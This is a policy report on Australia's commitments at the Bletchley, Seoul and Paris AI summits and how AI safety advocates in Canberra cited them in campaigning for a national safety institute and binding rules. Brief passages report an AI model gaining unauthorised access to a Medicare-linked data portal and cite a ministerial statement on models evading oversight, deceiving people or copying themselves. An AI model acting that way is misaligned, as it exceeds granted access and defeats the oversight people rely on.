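# Australia's AI summit commitments and their use by AI safety advocates in Canberra

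## What did Australia sign, and who wanted to use it?

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments held three international summits on artificial intelligence, and Australia agreed to at least one joint statement at each. The statements are soft commitments, meaning public undertakings between states that have political but no legal force. A small group of Australian advocates, worried about severe harm from advanced AI, began to quote them to the government. They wanted a national institute to test AI systems and binding rules for the riskiest ones. The government announced an institute in November 2025 and proposed a regulator in November 2026. It is hard to establish whether the summit statements had much influence on either decision, because other pressures on the government grew over the same years.

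### The three summits

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023 and focused mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On the first day, the UK Government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the risks and opportunities of these models. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, and Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, represented Australia.

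Besides signing the declaration, the ministers made some small practical commitments, which Husic's office set out in the Australian Government's *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*. Australia would share expertise with a new British testing institute, and Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, would sit on the panel overseeing an annual report on the science of frontier AI. The commitments did not include an Australian institute, and neither minister mentioned one to reporters, according to the transcript in the Australian Government's *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (2023). Marles welcomed the British and American institutes and looked forward to working with them. Husic said "I'm not worried about robots taking over" and named AI-generated disinformation as the bigger concern. According to Information Age, the magazine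 of the Australian Computer Society, he also refused to give a timetable for regulation in Australia, though he did speak of broad agreement that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

In the same week, Australia joined a second AI declaration that is easy to confuse with the first. Ministers announced it in the Australian Government's *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (2023). It was an American initiative about armed forces and humanitarian law, and the later campaign for an institute did not rely on it.

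An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for risks. Britain and the United States both announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Husic's office described the British one as a staff of researchers, machine-learning specialists and engineers who would evaluate models that leading companies were still developing. Such institutes usually have no power to regulate, so if their staff find a dangerous capability in a model, they cannot order the company to withhold it. Setting one up is therefore a much smaller step for a government than passing a law. Under the plan in the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, the Australian institute's staff likewise monitor and test AI systems and advise the existing regulators, who keep their responsibilities.

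South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Australia agreed to all three of the resulting texts, which appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, ten countries and the EU agreed at leaders' level to the Seoul Declaration and its annex on cooperation in AI safety science, the Seoul Statement of Intent. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. Australian advocates later relied more on the Seoul Declaration than on anything from Bletchley because it explicitly mentions safety institutes.

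It is not quite clear whether any Australian leader attended the online leaders' session that issued the outcome document. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, listed the participants and added that Australia took part "only in the outcome document". The Prime Minister of Canada also left Australia out of the attendees, but the Italian Government's *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes Australia's leader among those who joined. The Japanese account is probably right, because it is the most specific of the three and explains how Australia could sign without attending. Australia did take part in the ministers' session the next day, where Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications,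 Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), listed it among the governments present. None of this makes the signature count for less, though it does suggest that the leaders' session was not a high priority for the Australian prime minister.

Australia had no AI safety institute at the time, but after the Seoul summit the Australian Government (2024) said the country would join the planned international network of safety institutes, with the industry department coordinating.

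France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Australia signed the Paris Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, as did about 60 other countries by the French presidency's count, reported by VOV World (2025), a Vietnamese state broadcaster. The United States and Britain did not sign. The delegation photograph in the industry department's account, the Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), shows Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, and Lynette Wood, the ambassador to France, with three colleagues and the head of the OECD, but no minister. The photograph may not show every delegate, but if no minister attended, the federal election a few months away may explain why. Australian officials sat on the summit's steering committee, co-chaired side events with Malaysia and attended the second meeting of the International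 Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), of which Australia was one of ten founding members.

### Who matters in Canberra

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department) leads on AI policy, represents Australia in the Network and now houses the national institute. Husic was its minister from June 2022 to 12 May 2025. Advocates found him unreceptive at first. In July 2023, four months before Bletchley, they sent him an open letter. They complained in the accompanying release, Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, that he dismissed talk of catastrophic harm as "darkly negative".

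Senator Tim Ayres followed Husic as industry minister, with Andrew Charlton as assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. By 2026 Charlton was also cabinet secretary, according to a speakers' list from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). He talked about AI risk in terms the 2023 letter-writers would have recognised, and in one speech ranked misalignment, which he described as "systems pursuing goals that diverge from what we intended", above the other frontier risks. Computer Weekly reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave him the job of coordinating the Australian Standards for AI, the binding national framework announced in July 2026. AI systems improved a great deal in the roughly three years between Husic's remarks and Charlton's, so the change of minister may not explain the change of tone.

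Outsiders can also seek influence through Parliament. Albanese's Labor government has no majority in the Senate, the upper house, whose committees can summon officials and take evidence from the public. The Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. Advocates used its hearings to ask for a safety institute, according to Australian Manufacturing's *AI experts urge creation of National AI Safety Institute*. The committee finished in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. In 2026 another parliamentary committee was given a wide remit on AI, from productivity to national security, and is due to report by 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

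Australia's crossbench consists of the members and senators who belong to neither the government nor the main opposition. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the lower house, challenged Charlton's reliance on existing agencies in her *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). The Nightly reported in *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies* that Greens senator David Shoebridge called for an independent AI regulator in July 2026. Crossbenchers cannot make government policy, but they can question the government publicly, and it has to listen to some of them when it is short of votes.

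The Australians for AI Safety campaign organises open letters on AI risk. Its coordinator, Greg Sadler, is chief executive of Good Ancestors, a charity that works on "this century’s most challenging problems" (Australians for AI Safety, 2024). Before the 2025 election, the campaign set out its two main requests in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. It asked for an Australian AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act with mandatory guardrails. These guardrails are binding duties for high-risk AI, on which the government had consulted in 2024.

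The first open letter came before the first summit, so the summits cannot have created the campaign, but they could give it a better argument. When the government announced its institute, Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) described ministers as both delivering on their commitments and responding to calls that went back to 2023, though the campaign had an interest in claiming some of the credit.

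### How a signature can become leverage

To explain why a government would mind being reminded of a promise that nobody can make it keep, political scientists usually cite *Activists beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink 1998), a study of advocacy networks, in which shared principles connect activists across national borders. One tactic it describes is "accountability politics". A government takes a position in public, often because doing so is easy and makes it look good abroad. Campaigners then collect evidence of what the government has done since, and publish the two side by side. Ministers must close the gap, deny that there is one, or disown their own words, which is embarrassing in front of people whose good opinion they want. Campaigners can therefore move a government by pointing to something it has already said or signed, or to partners whose opinion it values.

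The best evidence that the tactic can work comes from human rights. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005) compares governments' treaty commitments with their records of repression between 1976 and 1999. It describes a "paradox of empty promises", in which governments often ratified treaties for show and some became more repressive afterwards, because ratification made them look respectable and harder to criticise. But the treaties also gave independent campaigners a standard to hold governments to, and links to global civil society were associated with better human rights practice. The paper also cites earlier work by Daniel Thomas on the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which socialist states made pledges they did not mean and activists later used those pledges against them. Helsinki is the closer parallel to an AI summit, because the Final Act was not a legally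 binding treaty either.

The comparison with human rights treaties is limited, because those treaties come with monitoring bodies and a large international movement, and the AI statements had neither. The first half of the paradox also matters as much as the second. A minister who has signed a declaration and joined a network can point to the signature when critics object, and may feel less need to do more.

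For accountability politics to work on Canberra, four things have to be in place.

The first is a public promise, specific enough to quote and hard for ministers to explain away. Campaigners said in their 2025 election material that Australia had made one when it committed to create an institute under the Seoul Declaration, but the text does not easily support so strong a reading.

There must also be a visible gap between what a government promised and what it has done. A missing institute is easy to show, because a country either has one or does not, and anyone can compare the country with its neighbours. In the same campaign, Sadler said Australia was the only signatory yet to meet its obligations. Gaps in regulation are harder to show, because a government can always point to its existing laws.

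For a broken commitment to matter, someone the government cares about has to notice, such as allies, voters or senators. *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, published in April 2025 on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, focused on allies and warned against breaking commitments to Britain, South Korea and the European Union. It did not list the United States, the ally whose opinion matters most in Canberra.

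Finally, the remedy has to be politically and financially feasible. The same article warned that an AI Act "might face a rocky political path" because American technology companies had already complained to Washington about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk models. It said an institute would carry no such risk. If that is right, the same signatures should have helped advocates more when they asked for an institute than when they asked for a law.

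### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The later entries concern domestic policy. In a July 2026 speech, Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department and new national standards (Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*). AAP's *Getting this right Labor unveils blueprint for AI* called the speech a shift away from the government's light-touch approach. The regulator followed in November, after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

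| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Advocates send Husic an open letter on AI risk |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit; Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration |
| 26 March 2024 | Senate sets up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit; Australia agrees all three texts |
| September 2024 | Government opens consultation on mandatory guardrails |
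| November 2024 | The Network launches with Australia as a founding member; the Senate committee reports |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit; Australia agrees the Paris Statement |
| March 2025 | Australians for AI Safety starts its election campaign |
| May 2025 | Labor wins the election; Ayres replaces Husic |
| 25 November 2025 | Government announces the Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Early 2026 | The institute becomes fully operational |
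| June 2026 | An OpenAI model gains access to the Medicare-linked portal |
| 15 July 2026 | Albanese announces the Office of AI and the Australian Standards for AI |
| September 2026 | Government orders a rapid review of the breach arrangements |
| 10 November 2026 | Albanese proposes binding safety standards for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them |

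## What do the declarations commit Australia to do?

Australia accepted nothing at Bletchley or Seoul that obliges it to set up an AI safety institute or pass a law on AI. The texts contain some fairly specific undertakings, mostly in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, although the 2025 campaign for an institute quoted the vaguer Seoul Declaration. How far a passage commits a government depends largely on its main verb. A government that "supports" or "commends" something only has to approve of it, while one that "plans" something has announced that it intends to act and will look bad if it doesn't.

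### Why none of this is a treaty obligation

Australian officials' standard test for whether a document of this kind is legally binding is what the participants intended, and officials choose their words to make that intention clear. According to *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, guidance from the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), instruments below treaty status "embody a political commitment" without creating legal rights or duties. The guidance lists "agree", "shall", "party" and "enter into force" as terms for treaties, and "decide", "will", "participant" and "come into effect" as terms for documents without legal force. The second list also includes joint statements and communiqués.

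The summit texts fit the non-binding list well. In Seoul the leaders called themselves "participants" and named their annex a statement of intent. They did not use "shall" or include any clause on disputes or entry into force. The Ministerial Statement opens with a section headed "Preamble", which DFAT tells its drafters to avoid in non-binding documents, but a heading in a text for 28 signatories is weak evidence that they meant to make a treaty.

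DFAT's *Australia's treaty-making process* lists six steps for making a treaty, and the lead minister needs a mandate from the foreign minister or cabinet before formal negotiations can start. Documents below treaty status do not go through this process, though DFAT's lawyers are supposed to check the wording for anything that looks binding. A government that ignores the Bletchley or Seoul texts therefore breaks no treaty, and the other signatories cannot take it to a tribunal.

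The campaign often uses the word "obligations", which DFAT keeps for treaties, using "commitments" for everything else. In the campaign's release of 24 March 2025, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), Greg Sadler said that Australia had yet to meet its "obligations". Strictly speaking, that was the wrong word, but the release also used "commitments", which was fair. It is harder to establish what Australia had committed to do.

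### Bletchley

Much of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) describes the risks of AI without promising anything. Its signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental. That sentence doesn't directly require any action, but it was useful to Australian campaigners because they had accused Husic of dismissing such talk, and now his own government had signed a document containing it.

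The agenda for frontier risk comes closest to a programme. The signatories said it "will focus on" building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". Under policies, they listed more transparency from developers, ways to measure and test the safety of models, and "relevant public sector capability".

The firm word "will" applies here only to what the agenda focuses on, not to what any country achieves. A government still consulting on its policy after two years can truthfully say that it is focusing on it. The signatories also left themselves wide discretion by recognising that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances" and telling countries to consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. It is hard to think of an AI policy that would clearly breach these terms. The item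 on public sector capability is the easiest to check, since a government either has people who can test a frontier model or does not.

The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a lesser-known document from the second day of the summit, supports the case for an institute better than the Bletchley Declaration does. It is the chair's statement from a session that brought together leaders of ten countries, including Australia, and the EU with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It records that governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing". The declaration contains no plan to spend money on anything that definite. Britain added that its own new institute would help other countries "develop their own capability", so it apparently expected some of them to do so.

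The statement is weak because governments do not sign a chair's summary, and the phrase "depending on their circumstances" would excuse nearly any level of spending. But the leaders in Seoul, with Australia listed among them, expressly acknowledged it at the start of their Statement of Intent, so it would have been awkward for Canberra to disown it.

### What the leaders agreed in Seoul

The campaign for an AI safety institute depended on paragraph 4 of the Seoul Declaration. In the copy that the Australian Government published, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts of the participants" to create or expand AI safety institutes. The leaders expressed support for these efforts but did not undertake to create anything themselves. The phrase "existing and ongoing" also limits their support to work already under way in May 2024, and Australia had not announced any such work at the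 time.

The efforts may concern institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", so a country could satisfy this with a university research programme or an existing regulator. In the second half of the paragraph, the leaders "strive to promote" cooperation on safety research and intend to share good practice through networks between these bodies. A government that tries to promote cooperation but fails has still met the commitment to strive.

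The campaign's March release quoted only the words "create or expand AI safety institutes" from this passage. It left out the preceding verb and the alternatives, and put "committed to" before the quoted words. A minister's office could easily have pointed this out by checking the full text.

The annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), uses even weaker language on institutes. The leaders only "commend the collective work" of creating or expanding them. They go further on science, where they "affirm our intention" to draw on shared assessments such as the International AI Safety Report, the expert review that began at Bletchley, and to let these guide and align national policies "where appropriate". They also declare a shared intent to take steps towards a common scientific understanding, but every step listed is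 optional. The steps "may include" exchanging tests and datasets, sharing information about what models can do, and monitoring safety incidents.

At the end, the leaders state a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". An ambition is about the weakest commitment a government can announce, but this one had a concrete object, and the governments carried it out within six months. A loosely worded plan that several governments want, and that requires little of them, can achieve more than a firm one that nobody is keen on.

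The UK Government, which hosted the process, overstated the strength of the texts before advocates did. On the day of the leaders' session, its press release announced that the agreement "has committed nations to work together to launch an international network", although the agreed text expressed only an "ambition" to do so. Anyone who read the press release but not the annex would have come away with roughly the campaign's view of how firm these promises were.

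### What the ministers added

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is in places firmer than the leaders' texts, even though it had to suit the EU and 27 countries, from the United States to Rwanda.

In paragraph 1.2 the ministers "recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. They did not define "frameworks", so a voluntary code might qualify, and they set no deadline. But they accepted the job as their own, whereas the leaders had only supported one another's efforts. They also covered the deployment and use of models, not just their development, which matters in Australia because people there use frontier models that companies build elsewhere. Advocates of an Australian AI Act would find more support here than in the Seoul Declaration.

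The next sentence is much less helpful to Australia, which imports its frontier AI. The ministers recognised an increasing role in promoting "credible external evaluations", meaning tests by someone other than the developer, but only for models "developed in our jurisdictions". Under this division, the American and British governments are responsible for the testing of their own companies' models, and Australia has almost nothing to do. A sceptical official could even use the passage to argue against an Australian institute, by asking why Australia should pay to test models that the American government is already testing.

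The Bletchley chair's statement contains the same limit but qualifies it. The participants said that testing at home did not affect governments' duty to protect their citizens wherever a model is deployed. They also planned to share results with countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. The ministers left both points out of paragraph 1.2. An importing country can therefore make a better argument from the Bletchley statement, even though it is older and less official.

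In paragraph 1.4, the ministers recognised as a severe risk that a model might be able or inclined to "evade human oversight" by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models". The wording is strong, but the action attached to it is modest, consisting of gathering more data and working with developers on safeguards. Six months earlier, Husic had told reporters that he was not worried about robots taking over. After Seoul, his government was on record as treating a similar risk as a serious policy problem.

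In paragraph 1.6, the ministers "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets", and to work together on testing guidelines, through their "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". They qualified the sharing with "as appropriate", and an institute is again only one of the options.

The commitment closest to a deliverable is in paragraph W3, near the end. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds of severe risk, meaning the points at which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. A model might cross one if, for example, it could substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The ministers also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. No other passage gave governments both a task and a date. The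 UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) again made the commitment sound stronger than it was, saying that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", when the ministers had planned only to identify them. The plan was also collective, so no single government would be to blame if it failed.

### What Australia had done by April 2025

In April 2025, a month before the federal election, The Strategist repeated the claim that Australia alone had not met its Seoul commitments. The table compares the main passages with Australia's record at that point. The strength ratings are judgements, and someone more generous to the advocates might raise one or two.

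| Passage | Verb and strength | What would count as compliance | What Australia had done by April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, risk-based policies | Agenda "will focus on"; moderate, with wide exits | A policy process aimed at frontier risks | Consulted on mandatory guardrails; passed no law |
| Bletchley Declaration, public sector capability | Agenda "will focus on"; moderate | Government staff or funding for safety testing | Had no dedicated testing body; could draw on CSIRO |
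| Bletchley chair's statement, investment in testing | "Plan"; fairly strong, but only a chair's summary | New money for testing or safety research | Had not announced an institute |
| Seoul Declaration, paragraph 4 | "Support"; weak | Backing for institutes, research programmes or similar bodies | Joined the Network; had no institute |
| Statement of Intent, shared assessments | "Affirm our intention"; moderate | Contributing to the International AI Safety Report and using it | Placed CSIRO's chief scientist on the report's panel |
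| Statement of Intent, network | "Shared ambition"; weak | Joining and taking part | Founding member |
| Ministerial Statement 1.2, frameworks | "Recognize our role"; moderate | A framework that covers frontier models in use in Australia | Consulted; had not settled on a framework |
| Ministerial Statement 1.2, external evaluations | "Recognize our increasing role"; moderate | Promoting outside tests of models built in Australia | Had little or nothing to test |
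| Ministerial Statement 1.4, evasion of oversight | "Acknowledge the necessity"; strong on the risk, weak on action | Working with developers on safeguards | Had no dedicated programme |
| Ministerial Statement 1.6, sharing methods | "Plan"; fairly strong | Exchange of tests and guidelines | Took part through the industry department and the Network |
| Ministerial Statement W3, thresholds | "Plan"; strongest, with a date | Proposals before February 2025 | No known Australian proposal |

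Australia had done better at joining efforts run by other governments than at building a testing body or a set of rules at home. But its record comes close to a clear shortfall only on the chair's statement and the thresholds plan, and the campaign did not base its complaint on either.

### Did Australia promise an institute?

The campaign described the promise in firmer terms over time. In March 2025, it said the participants at Seoul had "committed". By 14 May, another campaign release, *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), said Husic personally had "promised at the Seoul AI Summit" that Australia would create an institute.

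The public record from 2024 does not support this. When the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced shortly after the summit that Australia would join the Network, it did not mention an Australian institute. Five months after Seoul, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reported that Kenya and Australia had "yet to clearly state" whether they would establish one. The paper drew on public statements by institutes and officials, and on conversations with some of the officials. Husic may have said something in a closed session, but the paper would probably have mentioned a public promise.

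Even so, the advocates' reading is more reasonable than the grammar of paragraph 4 suggests. The leaders supported efforts "of the participants to this Declaration", and Australia was a participant. The ministers planned to exchange test data through their institutes or similar bodies, which they could do only if each of them had one or the other.

The Network's purpose is the better argument. The UK Government's press release announcing it said the agreement would bring together publicly backed institutions "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute". A country can join without an institute, though this is slightly odd, and the organisers allowed for it. ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes its debut* (2024) described those at the first meeting as institutes and "government-mandated offices". CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more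 institutes were on the way.

German observers also connect the Seoul texts with a national institute. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, says that at Seoul Germany expressly backed the building of institutes and that the government now plans to fulfil that pledge. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026), by the lawyers Pralle, Frei and colleagues, likewise treats the decision to found one as the implementation of a Seoul commitment. Neither Bitkom nor the lawyers had a stake in the Australian argument. But the Australian release dropped wording that they keep: both describe a commitment to *support* institutes, and Bitkom adds "comparable institutions".

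The wording of the Ministerial Statement counts against the advocates. The ministers make a plain promise when they say they "are committed" to AI education and to making AI resources more available to researchers. They never use that phrase in the section on safety, where they recognise, acknowledge, affirm and occasionally plan. Officials negotiate such wording with some care, so the omission is unlikely to be an accident.

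A minister could also have replied that Australia had already done what paragraph 4 describes, because CSIRO was a "relevant institution" and the industry department was coordinating Australia's part in the Network. Friendly observers have used the narrower reading too. When the government announced its institute in November 2025, the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university centre in Sydney, welcomed the decision and said it confirmed Australia's 2024 commitment "to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes". Australia's AI Safety Institute now describes the Seoul Declaration as confirming a commitment "to advance the science of AI safety".

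The declarations' wording supports the narrower reading. Australia endorsed a project to which an institute was the obvious contribution, but it did not promise to create one, and by early 2025 it had not done so.

### Was Australia the only signatory without one?

The March release said that Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul commitments "yet to establish an AISI" (AI safety institute). The claim is false if it covers the Ministerial Statement, whose signatories include Chile, Nigeria, Rwanda and Ukraine. None of these four appears even in the list of countries with institutes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). The campaign presumably meant the ten countries and the EU that agreed to the Seoul Declaration.

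Most of those had moved quickly. According to CSIS, Britain and the United States launched institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024. The EU's is its AI Office, which also regulates. Canada pledged C$50 million for an institute in April 2024, and South Korea announced one at the Seoul summit. France had not yet named an official institute, but two of its research bodies had set up a programme to evaluate general-purpose models, and CSIS expected the government to name one around the time of the Paris summit.

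The remaining two countries, Germany and Italy, are enough to disprove the claim. Both had signed the Statement of Intent and were potential members of the Network at its launch, but in September 2024 the United States confirmed that Kenya would take the last of the initial places. On 17 March 2025, a week before the Australian release, two researchers at the Kira Center, a German think tank, made almost the same complaint about their own government. Fox and Leicht (2025) wrote in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that only Germany and Italy remained outside the international network. Kira sent its case for an institute to several federal ministries the same day, according to the lobbying register entry for its *AI Security Institute* (2025). Campaigners in Canberra and Berlin were each telling their government that it was lagging behind, but the Germans had better evidence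 because Australia, unlike Germany, was in the Network.

On 8 June 2026, more than two years after Seoul, Germany's National Security Council decided to found an institute. Until then the federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, had done this kind of work, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Pralle and colleagues report that the institute began as a "virtual" body made up of staff from the BSI and the federal network regulator, that a spokesperson described this core as operational in early August, and that the formal announcement came on 31 August. Australia had announced its institute about six months before Germany decided to found one.

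Italy does not yet seem to have an institute that studies frontier models. It is missing from Bitkom's list of June 2026 and from Wählisch's of September. It does have a national AI institute in Turin, but Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* describes it as a body for application-driven research that should attract private investment, with €20 million a year from the government. Italy's regulators look very much like the "supervisory bodies" of paragraph 4, although their job is different from that of an institute studying frontier models. As Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hi-tech rules* explains, the digital agency will approve the bodies that certify AI systems, and the cybersecurity agency will inspect the market and impose penalties.

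Neither a strict nor a loose reading of "relevant institution" seems to support the campaign's claim. On a strict reading, at least three signatories had failed to comply. If bodies such as the BSI count, Germany had complied all along and perhaps Italy had as well, but Australia probably had too, since CSIRO and its industry department were working in the Network.

The EU's AI Office offers only weak support for the claim that Australia alone had no institute. The EU signed the Declaration in its own right and the office serves all its members, so it could be counted as an institute for Germany and Italy, though the campaign did not argue this in its release. But Germany and Italy also signed in their own names. Pralle and colleagues note that national security remains each member state's responsibility, while the AI Office supervises duties at EU level. And if the AI Office had been enough,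 the German government would have had no pledge left to fulfil in 2026.

The campaign could have made the narrower claim, almost certainly true, that Australia was the only Declaration signatory in the Network with neither an institute nor any sign of planning one. Kenya, also a Network member, had no institute or sign of one either, but it had signed only the ministers' text. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, still counted ten Network members in October 2025, a month before Australia announced its institute.

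## How did advocates turn the commitments into arguments?

Australian advocates were asking for a national AI safety body before the first summit. The argument that Australia had promised one seems to have first appeared in August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. From then on, advocates based that argument almost entirely on one phrase in the Seoul Declaration. They also made other arguments that would have worked nearly as well without the phrase.

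### Before the summits

The organisers of the July 2023 open letter listed its four requests in *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a post on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. They asked Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside better-known risks despite their uncertainty, work with other countries on international governance, and support AI safety research. At the same time, Good Ancestors coordinated submissions to a government consultation and held workshops to help people write them. About 50 people had attended by then, and roughly 70% said they would probably not have made a submission otherwise.

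The letter's four requests did not include an institute, but advocates were already considering something similar. In their release, Australians for AI Safety pointed to Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which develops testing tools, and to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, and complained that Australia had not yet proposed a similar national laboratory. In its own submission, summarised in *Safe and responsible AI*, Good Ancestors asked for an Australian AI lab that would both assess models and build safe ones. One signatory, Yanni Kyriacos, wrote in a draft letter to politicians that the group wanted "an AI Commission (or similar body)".

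These bodies are quite different. Building models costs far more than testing them, and a commission sounds more like a regulator. By the time the advocates appeared before the Senate in 2024, they had settled on an institute modelled on Britain's. The founding of the British institute around the time of Bletchley probably helped them more than the wording of the declaration, because it gave them a working example with a known budget.

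Someone involved in the letter commented under the forum post that Australia was "essentially certain" to be a sceptical voice in international negotiations if nothing changed. Less than four months later, Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the campaign needed to base its criticism on what the government did afterwards.

### The Senate inquiry

Greg Sadler gave evidence to the Senate committee on 16 August 2024, as did Soroush Pour, the chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a startup that tests AI models. *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024), the Australians for AI Safety campaign's release about the hearing, appears to contain the earliest use of the Seoul argument. It said that participants, including Australia, had "committed to" creating or expanding institutes, though it dated the Declaration three days late. It added that Husic had not said how Australia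 would approach the matter, but the campaign did not yet accuse anyone of breaking a promise.

The witnesses and submissions also made arguments that did not depend on Seoul. In a joint submission, more than 40 experts argued that Australia had yet to position itself to learn from global safety efforts and contribute to them. Pour said an institute could help create an export industry. Lee Hickin, who led Microsoft's AI policy work in Asia, told the senators that institutes were appearing in Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea, and that Australia had an opportunity to join them. Microsoft's support helped the campaign because ministers might have expected technology companies to object. However, a company may support a testing body because it would rather face one than a binding law.

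According to Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI*, the charity used its submission to explain how the government could set up an institute to evaluate advanced systems, drive research and work with foreign counterparts. Separately, the charity asked for a change to biosecurity rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA.

David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory and a member of the committee, took up the idea. After hearing how much Canada and Britain spent on their institutes, he said, "That seems very doable to me". When the committee reported in November, *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget. Pocock quoted Sadler's evidence that the existing National AI Centre promotes AI adoption, which competes with safety,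 and that Australia should follow the British model. He did not cite Seoul, Bletchley or any other summit text. The campaign's clearest success in Parliament before the election therefore seems to have owed more to the British example and the modest cost than to Australia's summit commitments.

Pocock made the recommendation in his own name, and the campaign later complained that neither major party had taken a position on it. The Coalition, the main opposition, was more concerned about regulation. The government's consultation on mandatory guardrails, which closed in early October 2024, included the option of a new AI Act covering the whole economy. In *Dissenting report*, the Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds did not necessarily oppose such an Act, but wanted guardrails that broad only "as a last resort". Pocock wanted the government to introduce guardrails legislation in the next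 sitting period.

The campaign based its second request on the consultation. Advocates of an AI Act could now ask the government to finish what it had started, which is a stronger position than asking it to honour a vague international text.

### The 2025 election

Signatories to the open letter of 24 March 2025 asked the next government for an institute and an AI Act. They included Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, and several Australian professors. Good Ancestors, the charity that had spent several months coordinating the campaign, explained its strategy in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. Forecasters put the chance of a hung parliament at about 40%, so small parties and independents might decide who governed. The charity had also chosen requests that it thought were realistic in Australian politics.

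By now the broken promise was the main argument. In the release that Journal of Cyber Policy carried, Sadler called it a "dangerous precedent" for Australia to make a formal commitment and not follow through. The campaign also used a domestic document this way, arguing that an institute could do the technical work needed to achieve the transparency and reliability that Australia's AI Ethics Principles call for. This may have been the safer argument, since the government had written the principles, but the campaign did not repeat it in its April and May releases.

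Two weeks later, an article in The Strategist brought the case to a security audience. The version on ASPI's site has no author note, but the Open Forum repost, *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, has one naming Sadler, the campaign's coordinator. Without that note, a reader could easily mistake the article for independent support from defence analysts, when Sadler was repeating his own claim that Australia alone had failed to deliver.

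Sadler adapted the case to his readers. He wrote about cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over advanced systems, and noted that China had created its own institute. Britain had just renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and he suggested that Australia use "security" too. The government used "safety" in the name when it founded the Australian institute.

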